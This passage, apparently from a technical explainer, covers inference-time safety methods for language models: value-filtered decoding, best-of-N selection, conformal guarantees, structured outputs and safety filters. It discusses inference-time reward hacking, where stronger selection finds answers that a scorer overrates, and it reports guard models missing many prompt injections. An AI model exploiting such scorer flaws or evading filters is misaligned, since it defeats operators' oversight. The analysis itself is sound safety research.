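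Reward models are a convenient substitute because many already exist, but they are trained to predict which of two finished answers people would prefer. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that training on finished answers does not restrict the scores for partial ones. In the extreme case, a reward model could score every partial text 0 and give a meaningful score only at the last token, when it is too late to redirect anything. They propose training on partial answers as well.

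### Three rules for the next token

Suppose a customer asks how many painkillers to take, and the model is about to draw the first token of its answer. "Take" has probability 0.6 and value 0.2. "Ask", as in "Ask a pharmacist", has probability 0.3 and value 0.9. "Your", as in "Your pharmacist can check", has probability 0.1 and value 0.95.

Exponential reweighting, also known as the Gibbs policy, multiplies each probability by e^(λV), where λ sets the strength of the reweighting, and rescales the results to sum to 1. At λ = 2, the products are 0.90, 1.81 and 0.67. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, for a single token, this rule best balances a high average value against a small departure from the original probabilities.

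Additive scoring comes from *ARGS* by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search. It takes the most probable tokens, adds w × V to the model's own score for each, and picks the highest total. (There is also a version that draws at random.)

Value-filtered decoding, the most recent of the three, removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that no other rule that excludes these tokens stays closer to the original probabilities.

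| First token | Original probability | Value | Gibbs policy, λ = 2 | ARGS, w = 1 | Value filter, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take" | 60% | 0.20 | 26% | total 0.80 | 0% |
| "Ask" | 30% | 0.90 | 54% | total 1.20, chosen | 75% |
| "Your" | 10% | 0.95 | 20% | total 1.05 | 25% |

The Gibbs policy still starts a quarter of answers with "Take". ARGS picks "Ask" every time, and would for any w between 0.43 and 4. Below that range it picks "Take", and above it picks "Your".

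The rules differ most on answers that were already safe. If all three tokens had values between 0.9 and 0.99, the filter at c = 0.5 would leave their probabilities unchanged, while the Gibbs policy would still shift them slightly. Over a few hundred tokens, these small shifts change almost every answer. The filter's software first draws a token from the original model and keeps it if its value is at least c. If it rejects the token, it draws more candidates and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does. An answer whose tokens all pass is therefore exactly what the original model would have written.

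With ARGS, Khanov and colleagues raised the average reward on LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, by 20 percent, though they measured it with the same reward model that had guided the text. As w grew, the reward rose and then fell, and the answers became less coherent. Operators usually set λ and w by hand. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* instead derives the balance between reward and safety cost from a safety constraint. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes another way to change less text, by intervening only where the model is uncertain about the next token.

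An older method does without a value function. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, train one small model, the expert, on acceptable text and another, the anti-expert, on unacceptable text. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the token scores of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the software draws from

softmax(z + s × (z⁺ − z⁻))

where s is the strength. A token gains probability if the expert finds it more likely than the anti-expert does. When GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of each harmless prompt, at least one was toxic for 52 percent of the prompts, and the method cut this to 13 percent with some loss of fluency. It also worked on a version of GPT-3 that revealed only its 100 most probable tokens. But like the Gibbs policy, it changes the probabilities at every step, whether or not the answer needs it.

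### A bound on needless changes

A needless change happens when the filter rejects a token in an answer that would have ended up safe. Take a prompt that the original model answers safely with probability p. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with the exact value function,

chance that the filter changes a safe answer ≤ c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

For a prompt with p = 0.95, the last fraction is 1/19. At c = 0.5, the first fraction is 1 and the bound is 5.3 percent. At c = 0.1, the first fraction is 1/9 and the bound is 0.6 percent.

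The proof tracks a number, S, as the answer grows. S is the share of the model's unsafe answers that begin with the text so far, divided by the share of its safe answers that do, so it starts at 1. Suppose one answer in ten to this prompt begins with "Take", and 68 percent of those end safely, compared with 98 percent of the rest. "Take" then opens 64 percent of the unsafe answers but only 7.2 percent of the safe ones, so S becomes 8.9 after "Take" and 0.39 after any other opening. The average of S over the safe answers is still 1 (7.2 percent of 8.9 plus 92.8 percent of 0.39).

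The same thing happens at every later token, so among safe answers S behaves like the money of a gambler who has no advantage. Bayes' rule gives S = (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p), so for this prompt V drops to 0.5 exactly when S reaches 19. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens in a safe answer is at most 1 in 19. For V to drop to 0.1, S has to reach 171. The bound holds for answers of any length because Ville's inequality covers all the tokens together.

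The bound on the share of safe answers altered is uninformative when the threshold c is at least p, the probability of a safe answer, because the bound is then at least 100 percent. If the model answers a prompt safely only 40 percent of the time, for example, the bound at c = 0.5 is 150 percent. Even for the prompt with p = 0.95, a strict threshold of 0.9 gives a bound of 47 percent. The same formula applies to a mixture of prompts, with p replaced by the overall share of safe answers, because a prompt that rarely gets a safe answer contributes few safe answers that could be altered. A model that is safe 86 percent of the time has a bound of 16 percent at c = 0.5.

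With the exact value function, the filter would also block every unsafe answer. A finished unsafe answer has a value of 0, which is below any threshold, so the filter would reject its last token if it had not intervened sooner. The operator could therefore set c very low and remove every unsafe answer while changing almost no safe ones. Einbinder and colleagues prove the weaker results that the filtered model is at least as safe as the original on every prompt and that, after every token the filter accepts, the chance of a safe ending is at least c. The practical difficulty is that nobody has the exact value function.

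### When the value is only an estimate

The gambling argument works only if V is the true probability. A useless classifier that gives every text a value of 0.4 would reject every token at c = 0.5, although the formula gives an upper bound of 5.3 percent on needless changes for the prompt above. Real classifiers are much better, but in Einbinder and colleagues' experiments their estimates still differed from the observed safety rates by 13 to 20 percentage points on average.

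They restore a guarantee with conformal risk control. Here the target α limits needless changes, not unsafe answers.

1. Collect answers that the original model wrote and the judge labelled safe.
2. Run the classifier after every token of each answer and record the lowest value it gives. A threshold c would have changed the answer exactly when this lowest value is below c.
3. Set c as high as conformal risk control allows.

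With 999 safe answers and α at 5 percent, the rule allows 49 changes, as before, so c is the fiftieth-lowest value on the list. Raising c can only add changes to this list, so the loss never falls as c rises, as the method requires. The probability that the filter changes the next safe answer is then at most 5 percent, averaged over calibration sets. A pharmacy that wants 95 percent confidence for its own calibration set could instead test thresholds in a fixed sequence from the lowest upward.

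This guarantee holds for any classifier, however bad. With the useless one, every lowest value is 0.4, so the procedure sets c at 0.4 and the filter never rejects anything. No safe answer changes, but every unsafe answer reaches the customer. The calibration set contains no unsafe answers, so it can't bound how many remain.

To get such a limit, the pharmacy has to run the filtered model itself at each threshold in a fixed list and apply Learn then Test, counting unsafe answers as failures. Conformal risk control is not valid for this second test, because an estimated filter can make an individual answer worse. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' examples, the original model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb, but the filtered model began with the same words and then started to describe one.

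Other methods try to limit the remaining risk directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a model whose risk is already known to be acceptable. It limits a newer model's probability of producing any output to a multiple of the first model's, and uses calibration data to choose that multiple. This suits an operator who already has a model with known acceptable risk, but the method can't create one. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) proves that a suitable decoding rule keeps an answer's total safety cost under a limit with probability approaching one. The result depends on finding the optimal rule, and it covers only what the cost function measures.

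### What value filtering achieved

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, which include many harmful requests. They compared the filter with ARGS; controlled decoding, which approximates the Gibbs policy; and CARDS, which targets the same policy by accepting or rejecting candidate tokens. All the methods used the same classifier. The classifier reads the model's activations, so an operator with only API access could not use it.

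The results for HH-RLHF, where the judge rated 84 percent of the original model's answers safe, were:

| Target for needless changes | Safe answers | Helpful answers | Answers left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 69 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 62 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 45 |

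The guarantee held up well, and the measured rate of needless changes stayed close to the target throughout. But at a target of 5 percent, the filter did not measurably improve safety. It changed about 17 percent of all answers, and needless changes can account for only about 4 of those 17 points, so it must have altered most of the unsafe answers without making them safe. At a low threshold, the filter probably swaps a word or two and lets the answer continue in the same direction.

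The safety gains came at looser targets. At 45 percent, the share of unsafe answers fell from 16 to 6.5 percent, but that setting allows nearly half of the safe answers to change. Some of those changes may be harmless, since one different word counts as a change. Helpfulness fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, which may be partly chance because each helpfulness figure has a standard error of 3.5 points. The judge also had to rate any refusal as unhelpful, even when the request was for help with a crime. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the original Mistral model gave advice on planning a heist. The filtered model offered tips on appraising jewellery, which is safer but counts as unhelpful.

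The filter's clearest advantage is that it left many answers unchanged and kept the rest closer to the original in meaning, whereas the other methods changed every answer. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as they did, and sometimes better, though not on PKU-SafeRLHF. It also ran at a similar speed, but slowed down at strict thresholds because it had to draw more candidates. At the 85 percent target, 68 percent of HH-RLHF answers contained at least one position where none of the 40 candidates passed.

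The same Llama model labelled the answers used to train the classifier and judged the results, so the classifier may have partly learned that model's biases. The researchers agreed with the model's judgments on 91 percent of a balanced sample of 280 answers.

Einbinder and colleagues also argue that a filter tolerates errors in the estimated values better than the Gibbs policy does. This is true when the values lie far from the threshold. In the painkiller example, errors of up to 0.1 would not affect the filter, but they could shift up to about 10 percent of the probability under the Gibbs policy at λ = 2. If the true value of "Ask" were 0.55, however, an error of 0.1 could make the filter remove it, shifting 75 percent of the probability.

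Their experiment supports the claim only modestly. When they added random noise to the estimates, the filter remained safer than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, the filter was often safer to begin with, and it lost more safety than controlled decoding did. At the strongest noise, its share of safe answers on PKU-SafeRLHF had fallen from 93.5 to 87.5 percent, while controlled decoding stayed at 79.5 percent. Controlled decoding also ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the study, where noise has little effect.

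### Guaranteeing the form of an answer

For some requirements, software can check exactly whether a partial answer can still meet them. Suppose the pharmacy's ordering system accepts only JSON, a standard format for data with named fields, and a schema lists the required fields. In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser works out at each step which tokens could still lead to valid text, and the software sets the probability of all others to zero. The result is valid by construction, so the operator needs neither a calibration set nor a failure probability. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises responses that comply with the schema on this basis. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* makes a similar promise, except when the model refuses to answer or the answer stops early.

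Masking invalid tokens can distort what the model would otherwise write. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a format that allows either 00000 or a 1 followed by any four digits, each 0 or 1. If a model assigns equal probability to every five-digit binary string, it should produce each of the 17 valid strings one time in 17. Both 0 and 1 are valid first digits, so masking leaves them at 50 percent each. After a 0, masking forces four more zeros, so 00000 comes up half the time.

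The mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one. The value function gives that likelihood, which is 1/16 after an opening 0 and 1 after an opening 1. Multiplying each token's probability by its value, as Yang and Klein do, gives the correct odds of 1 to 16. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate this correction from the parser's internal state. Their method brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking alone, by a standard measure, and took at most 25 percent longer. A method that corrects the distribution by repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long as masking.

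None of this makes the content correct. A schema can require a number in the field for the maximum dose, but a wrong number satisfies the schema as well as the right one does. The schema may not even be able to set an upper limit, since Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists numerical constraints among the features the service does not support.

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract facts from documents into a given schema, and measured both how well the models followed the schema and how accurately they filled it in. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, followed the schema in 99 percent of cases and filled in 80 percent of the values correctly, but only 47 percent of its responses were correct in every field. The best model for each type of source got 83 percent of values right on ordinary text,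 67 percent on text from scanned documents and 24 percent on meeting transcripts. The scoring is strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American". Even so, an operator who checked only the format would have missed nearly all of these errors.

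## What is gained by generating several answers and choosing among them?

Some errors, such as a wrong dose, are easier to check for once an answer is finished, so an operator can let the model write several complete answers and return only one. The standard method is best-of-N, in which the model writes N independent answers to the same question, a scorer rates each one, and the customer gets the highest-rated answer. The scorer may be a reward model or a verifier, which is a more objective check such as a set of software tests. Best-of-N multiplies the computation needed for generation by N, though the model can write the answers in parallel.

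### Finding a good answer and recognising it

Suppose the assistant has a 30 percent chance of answering a certain hard question well. The chance that eight independent attempts all fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent, so at least one of the eight answers is good about 94 percent of the time. Selection cannot do better than that. A scorer that picks at random returns a good answer only 30 percent of the time. A scorer that picks a good answer in four out of five cases where there is one gives the customer a good answer about 75 percent of the time.

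The calculation also assumes that the 0.3 applies to this particular question. A model that always answers 30 percent of questions well and never answers the rest well has the same average, but eight attempts with that model are no better than one.

Majority voting needs no scorer because it returns the most common answer among the candidates. It relies on the observation, described in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023), that recurring answers are more likely to be correct. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability 0.6, the majority of nine attempts is right with probability 0.73. But that probability falls to 0.27 if each attempt is right with probability 0.4, because voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. Voting suits short answers, such as a dose, but is harder to apply to paragraphs of advice,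 since no two will be identical.

### How far selection moves the model

The usual measure of how much an intervention changes a model's output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over answers from the altered system, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. For best-of-N,

KL divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

With N = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

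Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers have treated it as exact. Suppose a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, and the scorer prefers one of them. Selection can at most double the preferred answer's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to exact when N is not too large and every individual answer is improbable, as with long texts.

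The highest-scoring of N answers beats a fresh answer from the original model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, by the scorer's own ratings. With 16 candidates, that limit is 94 percent, because the fresh answer is as likely as any of them to be the best of all 17.

A simpler bound matters more for safety. Best-of-N can make no answer more than N times as likely as before, because it can return only one of the N candidates. If the original model breaks the pharmacy's rule in at most 1 percent of answers, best-of-16 breaks it in at most 16 percent, even with the worst possible scorer. A certificate that bounds the failure rate of single answers therefore guarantees only a bound N times as high for best-of-N.

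### Why more candidates can make answers worse

Suppose 30 percent of the assistant's answers to a question are good, 69 percent are poor, and 1 percent are traps, which are thorough, confident answers that contain a wrong dose. The scorer correctly ranks good answers above poor ones but ranks traps highest. Best-of-N then returns a good answer only if the N candidates include at least one good answer and no traps, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

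| N | A good answer is among the candidates | Best-of-N returns a good answer | Best-of-N returns a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 4 | 76% | 73% | 4% |
| 8 | 94% | 87% | 8% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 85% | 15% |
| 64 | 100% | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 100% | 8% | 92% |

The chance of returning a good answer peaks at 88 percent with N = 10 and then falls sharply, although the average rating of the returned answers keeps rising. The scorer misrates only one answer in a hundred, but a large enough search will almost always find one of these.

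Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that the gain depends heavily on the reward model used to score the answers. They had Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, generate 8,192 answers to each of the school maths problems in GSM8K, and selected the highest-scoring one. Compared with single answers, accuracy was 5.6 percent lower with the weakest of four reward models and 13.1 percent higher with the largest.

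Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define this failure, inference-time reward hacking, as occurring when stronger selection, beyond some threshold, lowers the true reward while the scorer's reward and the KL divergence continue to rise. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

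Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem, too general as stated, that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, under conditions that best-of-N meets. Suppose that, in order from the scorer's lowest rating to its highest, the first 50 percent of answers are good, the next 40 percent bad, the next 9 percent good and the top 1 percent bad. The chance of returning a good answer then falls from 59 percent at N = 1 to 37 percent at N = 3, rises to 71 percent at N = 25, and falls again. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the scorer's rating increases, as in the example with traps. An operator searching for the best N should therefore test a range of values and not stop at the first decline.

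### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N makes the choice less extreme. Instead of always taking the top candidate, the software picks candidate i with probability

e^(λrᵢ) / (e^(λr₁) + … + e^(λr_N))

where r is the scorer's rating. At λ = 0 the pick is random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Suppose the scorer in the example gives poor answers 0, good ones 0.8 and traps 1. With λ = 5 and a very large number of candidates, soft selection returns a good answer 88 percent of the time and a trap 8 percent of the time, because good answers outnumber traps thirty to one and traps score only slightly higher. Ordinary best-of-256 returned a good answer only 8 percent of the time.

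Soft best-of-N applies the exponential reweighting of the Gibbs policy to complete answers instead of tokens. Exact reweighting usually requires too much computation, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) lists soft best-of-N among the practical ways to approximate it. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) applies the same rule to one reasoning step at a time.

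The operator still has to choose λ. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of answers that have both the scorer's rating and a trusted rating, perhaps from a slower and better judge. It searches for the λ at which a higher rating no longer goes with higher true quality among the selected answers. In one test, the researchers made the scorer wrong about the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection achieved roughly 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

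Tuning also avoided the decline with small reward models trained on preference labels, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted. When a scorer conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which is equivalent to using the original model. These tests used a larger reward model's rating as "true" quality, so they show that tuning can match a trusted scorer but don't show whether that scorer is right.

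Another remedy is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

### Is best-of-N the best way to choose?

Huang and colleagues argue that best-of-N is suboptimal even with the right N. They judge a method by its expected true reward and measure the scorer's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between its ratings and the true rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a better model is, leaving out constants and logarithms,

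C/N + ε√N

C is larger when the original model rarely writes the answers that the better model favours. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a good candidate is more likely to turn up, but the second term grows because so are answers that the scorer badly overrates. At the best N, the shortfall is of order ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-N can do no better. The best possible method achieves order ε, so for an ε of 0.001, its shortfall is roughly 0.001, compared with 0.01 for best-of-N.

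The researchers' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches this optimum. It never picks an answer rated below a cut-off, and above the cut-off the chance of picking an answer rises linearly, not exponentially, with its rating. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. On GSM8K with the weakest scorer, it raised accuracy by 0.9 percent, while best-of-N lowered it by 5.6 percent. With the largest scorer, it raised accuracy by 12.4 percent and best-of-N raised it by 13.1 percent. The comparison favours the new method because the researchers used its best setting but kept best-of-N at 8,192 candidates. Even so, many of the differences were within statistical error.

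Block then co-wrote a reply that partly defends best-of-N, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). They judge methods by win rate, which is how often the returned answer is better than one from the original model, with ties counting as half. They measure the scorer's error by how often it orders a pair of answers wrongly. By these standards, plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

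This method still gets worse when N is too large, so the paper proposes drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top N/M. With N = 400 and M = 4, that means a random choice from the 100 highest-rated answers. In the example with traps, about 4 of those 100 are traps, so the choice is a good answer about 96 percent of the time. Drawing more answers no longer does any harm, but the operator has to choose M.

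The two analyses disagree because they differ on whether the size of a quality difference matters. Expected reward depends on that size, while win rate counts only which answer is better. Sriraman and Block argue that the numerical value of a reward means little because reward models learn from comparisons between answers. This goes too far, since under the standard statistical model that Liu and colleagues describe, comparisons reveal the differences between rewards, though not their absolute level.

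For safety, the size of the difference in quality between answers often matters greatly. An assistant that words 95 out of 100 answers slightly better but gives a dangerous dose in the other five has a win rate of 95 percent. An operator whose losses vary in severity should therefore care about expected loss. If every answer either passes or fails, win rate and expected loss agree up to a constant factor, and both analyses find that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

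### Guarantees for a set of answers

None of these results bounds the failure rate of a particular system, because ε, C and the error on pairs are unknown in practice. Conformal Language Modeling, by Quach and colleagues, gives such a bound, but for a set of answers instead of a single one. It builds the set as follows.

1. Draw a new answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is below a threshold. Quach and colleagues use the model's own probability for the answer, adjusted for length.
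3. Discard it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
4. Otherwise add it, and stop if a confidence score for the whole set has reached a third threshold. If not, return to step 1, up to a maximum of 20 draws.

The method uses Learn then Test to choose its three thresholds, so its guarantee has the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, at least a fraction 1 − α of future prompts will get a set that contains at least one acceptable answer. The method uses part of the calibration data to find a good order for fixed-sequence testing. The operator then chooses the passing combination of thresholds that gives the smallest sets and the fewest wasted draws.

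A stopping rule is useful because questions differ in difficulty. If every answer to every question were acceptable with probability 0.3, the operator could always draw the same number of answers, log α / log 0.7 rounded up, which is nine for an α of 5 percent. With real questions, a good confidence score lets the software stop early on easy ones. Hard questions limit how low a failure rate the operator can certify. If 12 percent of questions have no acceptable answer after 20 draws, no choice of thresholds can bring the failure rate below 12 percent.

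Quach and colleagues tested the method on radiology reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average failure rate stayed within the target throughout. On the trivia questions, stopping rules that used the model's probabilities produced sets that were, on average across targets, less than half the size of those produced by drawing a fixed number of answers. The method assumes that prompts are independent, so the guarantee doesn't cover successive turns of one conversation. The guarantee still holds if an automatic check for acceptability is stricter than the real standard, but it may not hold if the check is more lenient.

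### Fewer answers to check

Calibration can take a lot of work when experts have to judge the answers. Conformal Language Modeling needs a fixed number of judgments for each calibration case, up to 20 in the experiments. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) reduces this number with a method called SCOPE-Gen, which first generates a set of answers, then removes near-duplicates, then removes low-quality answers.

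The final set contains an acceptable answer only if the first step produces one and neither filter removes every acceptable answer. The chance of success is therefore the product of the three steps' success probabilities, and the operator can calibrate each step on its own share of the data. If each step succeeds with probability 0.888, for example, the whole process succeeds 70 percent of the time. At every step, the expert can stop checking at the first acceptable answer.

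Using 600 calibration cases and a target failure rate of 30 percent, Kladny and colleagues compared the two methods:

| Task | Checks per case, Conformal Language Modeling | Checks per case, SCOPE-Gen | Set size, Conformal Language Modeling | Set size, SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 6.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Radiology reports | 20 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 7.4 |
| News summaries | 20 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 3.7 |

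For radiology reports, this reduces the total number of checks from 12,000 to about 2,500. These checks are made during calibration, so the saving doesn't directly reduce the number of answers the model writes for each customer. Capping Conformal Language Modeling at 10 draws was a poor substitute, since 82 percent of its calibrations on radiology reports then failed to find a valid setting, compared with 24 percent at 20 draws and 20 percent for SCOPE-Gen.

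Part of SCOPE-Gen's advantage comes from a weaker guarantee. Like conformal risk control, it bounds only the average failure rate over calibration sets, whereas Conformal Language Modeling gives a high-probability bound. Kladny and colleagues required both methods to meet the same average. A method that fails on at most 26 percent of prompts with 95 percent confidence meets a 30 percent average, so Conformal Language Modeling had to meet a stricter limit. Automatic checks also replaced experts in all the experiments, so the reduction in human work is an estimate.

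### Why a set is worth less than an answer

A set of answers guaranteed to contain an acceptable one is most useful to someone who can recognise it. A radiologist can pick the right report from seven drafts, but a pharmacy's customer can't tell which of "two tablets", "four tablets" and "eight tablets" is right. If only one of seven answers is acceptable, a customer who picks at random will get it one time in seven. A scorer could choose instead, but it would also have to identify a good answer, and the guarantee for the set does not cover the scorer's mistakes.

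A set of answers is most useful when someone can verify them easily and reliably. If the candidates are programs and a complete test suite decides whether a program is acceptable, the software can run the tests and return a program that passes. A guarantee that the set contains an acceptable answer then becomes a guarantee that the returned answer is acceptable. For safety, an acceptable answer usually doesn't make up for a dangerous one in the same set, so the operator has to bound the chance that at least one answer is a violation, which grows with the size of the set.

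### Certifying N and the selection rule

An operator who wants to return one answer can certify the whole selection process with Learn then Test, treating each combination of N and a selection rule as a candidate setting. The pharmacy first fixes the prompt, the temperature, the scorer and a value of λ using other data. It then draws 32 answers to each of 300 calibration questions. For N = 8 it uses the first eight, and likewise for the other values, so it needs no further generation. A judge labels only the answers that some setting would return. With invented counts, the failures among the 300 returned answers might be:

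| N | Highest-rated answer | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 13 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 16 | 5 | 4 |
| 32 | 11 | 5 |

The table contains eleven different settings, because the two rules are identical at N = 1. With α and δ both at 5 percent, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0045, which allows up to five failures. Four settings pass, namely the highest-rated answer with N = 8 or 16 and soft selection with N = 16 or 32. The pharmacy can choose N = 8, which generates the fewest answers. The list of settings could also include majority voting or a random pick from the top quarter.

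The simpler rule of conformal risk control isn't valid here, because a larger N can replace a good returned answer with a bad one. It would be valid for choosing the size of an unfiltered set of answers, since adding answers can't remove an acceptable one.

The judge has to be a person or a different model from the scorer. If one model did both jobs, it would approve the traps it had just selected, and the failure count would be too low. The certificate is also valid only if the software always returns one of the candidates. If the pharmacy wants the software to decline when even the best rating is low, it has to add that rule to the list of settings before testing.

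## How well do filters on inputs and outputs work?

Where best-of-N has to return one of its candidates, a filter can block a request or an answer outright.

### Four ways to build a filter

A trained classifier is a network that scores text, usually by estimating how likely it is to break a rule. It learns from examples of text labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It can be small and fast, but adding a rule requires new examples and more training.

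A safety-tuned model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a language model trained further to label text as safe or unsafe according to a list of harms.

A general-purpose model can also act as a filter with only a prompt that states the rules, and Jawad and colleagues certified prompts for such filters. The answering model can also judge its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's software adds a short instruction after each answer, and Claude replies with a brief safety assessment. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, which may be wrong. Because the assessment comes after the answer, it helps staff find misuse but doesn't block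 that answer.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the answering model's activations as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes back to a diagnostic technique for finding out what information a network's activations contain. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), probes can score every token as the model writes it, so they can flag harm partway through an answer. They also use little compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes 8 billion. Like steering, a probe requires access to the activations.

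Accuracy varies widely between filters. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models, and one of the better ones, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6 percent of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1 percent of safe ones. Google's ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 made far more false blocks than misses. Some false blocks occur because a harmless prompt contains an alarming word, such as when a student worries about "bombing" a test. The guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4 percent of a set of such prompts.

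A filter can also do well on one kind of violation and badly on another. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85 percent of a curated set of violations while blocking 9 percent of acceptable cases. It caught only 54 percent of prompt injections aimed at AI agents, while blocking 10 percent of acceptable cases. The pharmacy therefore has to test a filter on violations of its own rules rather than rely on the filter's published accuracy.

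### Setting the threshold

An operator can set a threshold that caps false blocks using only harmless examples, which are plentiful. The operator scores the examples with the filter and places the threshold so that only a few score above it.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set its threshold to allow at most three alerts on 192 legitimate replies from AI agents. Three alerts would be 1.6 percent of the sample, but if the replies are independent, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true false-block rate is 4.0 percent at 95 percent confidence. The bound holds even though the same replies set the threshold, because the researchers fixed the rule in advance. Conformal risk control would allow two alerts to keep the average false-block rate below 2 percent, while guaranteeing a rate below 2 percent with 95 percent confidence would allow no alerts.

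Staff may want to move the threshold later without collecting new data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses an inequality that covers every threshold at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the actual false-block rate exceeds the rate observed on m safe examples by at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2m). At 95 percent confidence, this margin is 9.8 percentage points for 192 examples and 1.4 points for 10,000.

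As with value filtering, limiting how often a filter blocks acceptable text does not limit how often it misses violations. Bounding the miss rate requires a labelled sample of violations, and errors in the labels can make the bound wrong.

The scores also have to be fine-grained enough to set a useful threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8 percent of its scores were practically 0 or 1. When the researchers limited false positives to 1 percent, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of violations it catches).

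### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and blocks 0.05 percent of the harmless ones. With these invented figures, a day's results are roughly:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 5,000 | 9,994,000 | 9,999,000 |

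Only 16 percent of the blocked requests are harmful, although the filter handles 99.95 percent of harmless requests correctly. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If one request in 100 were harmful, 95 percent of the same filter's blocks would be correct. If harmful requests stayed rare and the false-block rate were 1 percent, the filter would make about 100,000 false blocks a day, and fewer than one block in 100 would be correct. Catching every harmful request instead of 95 percent of them would add only 50 correct blocks a day.

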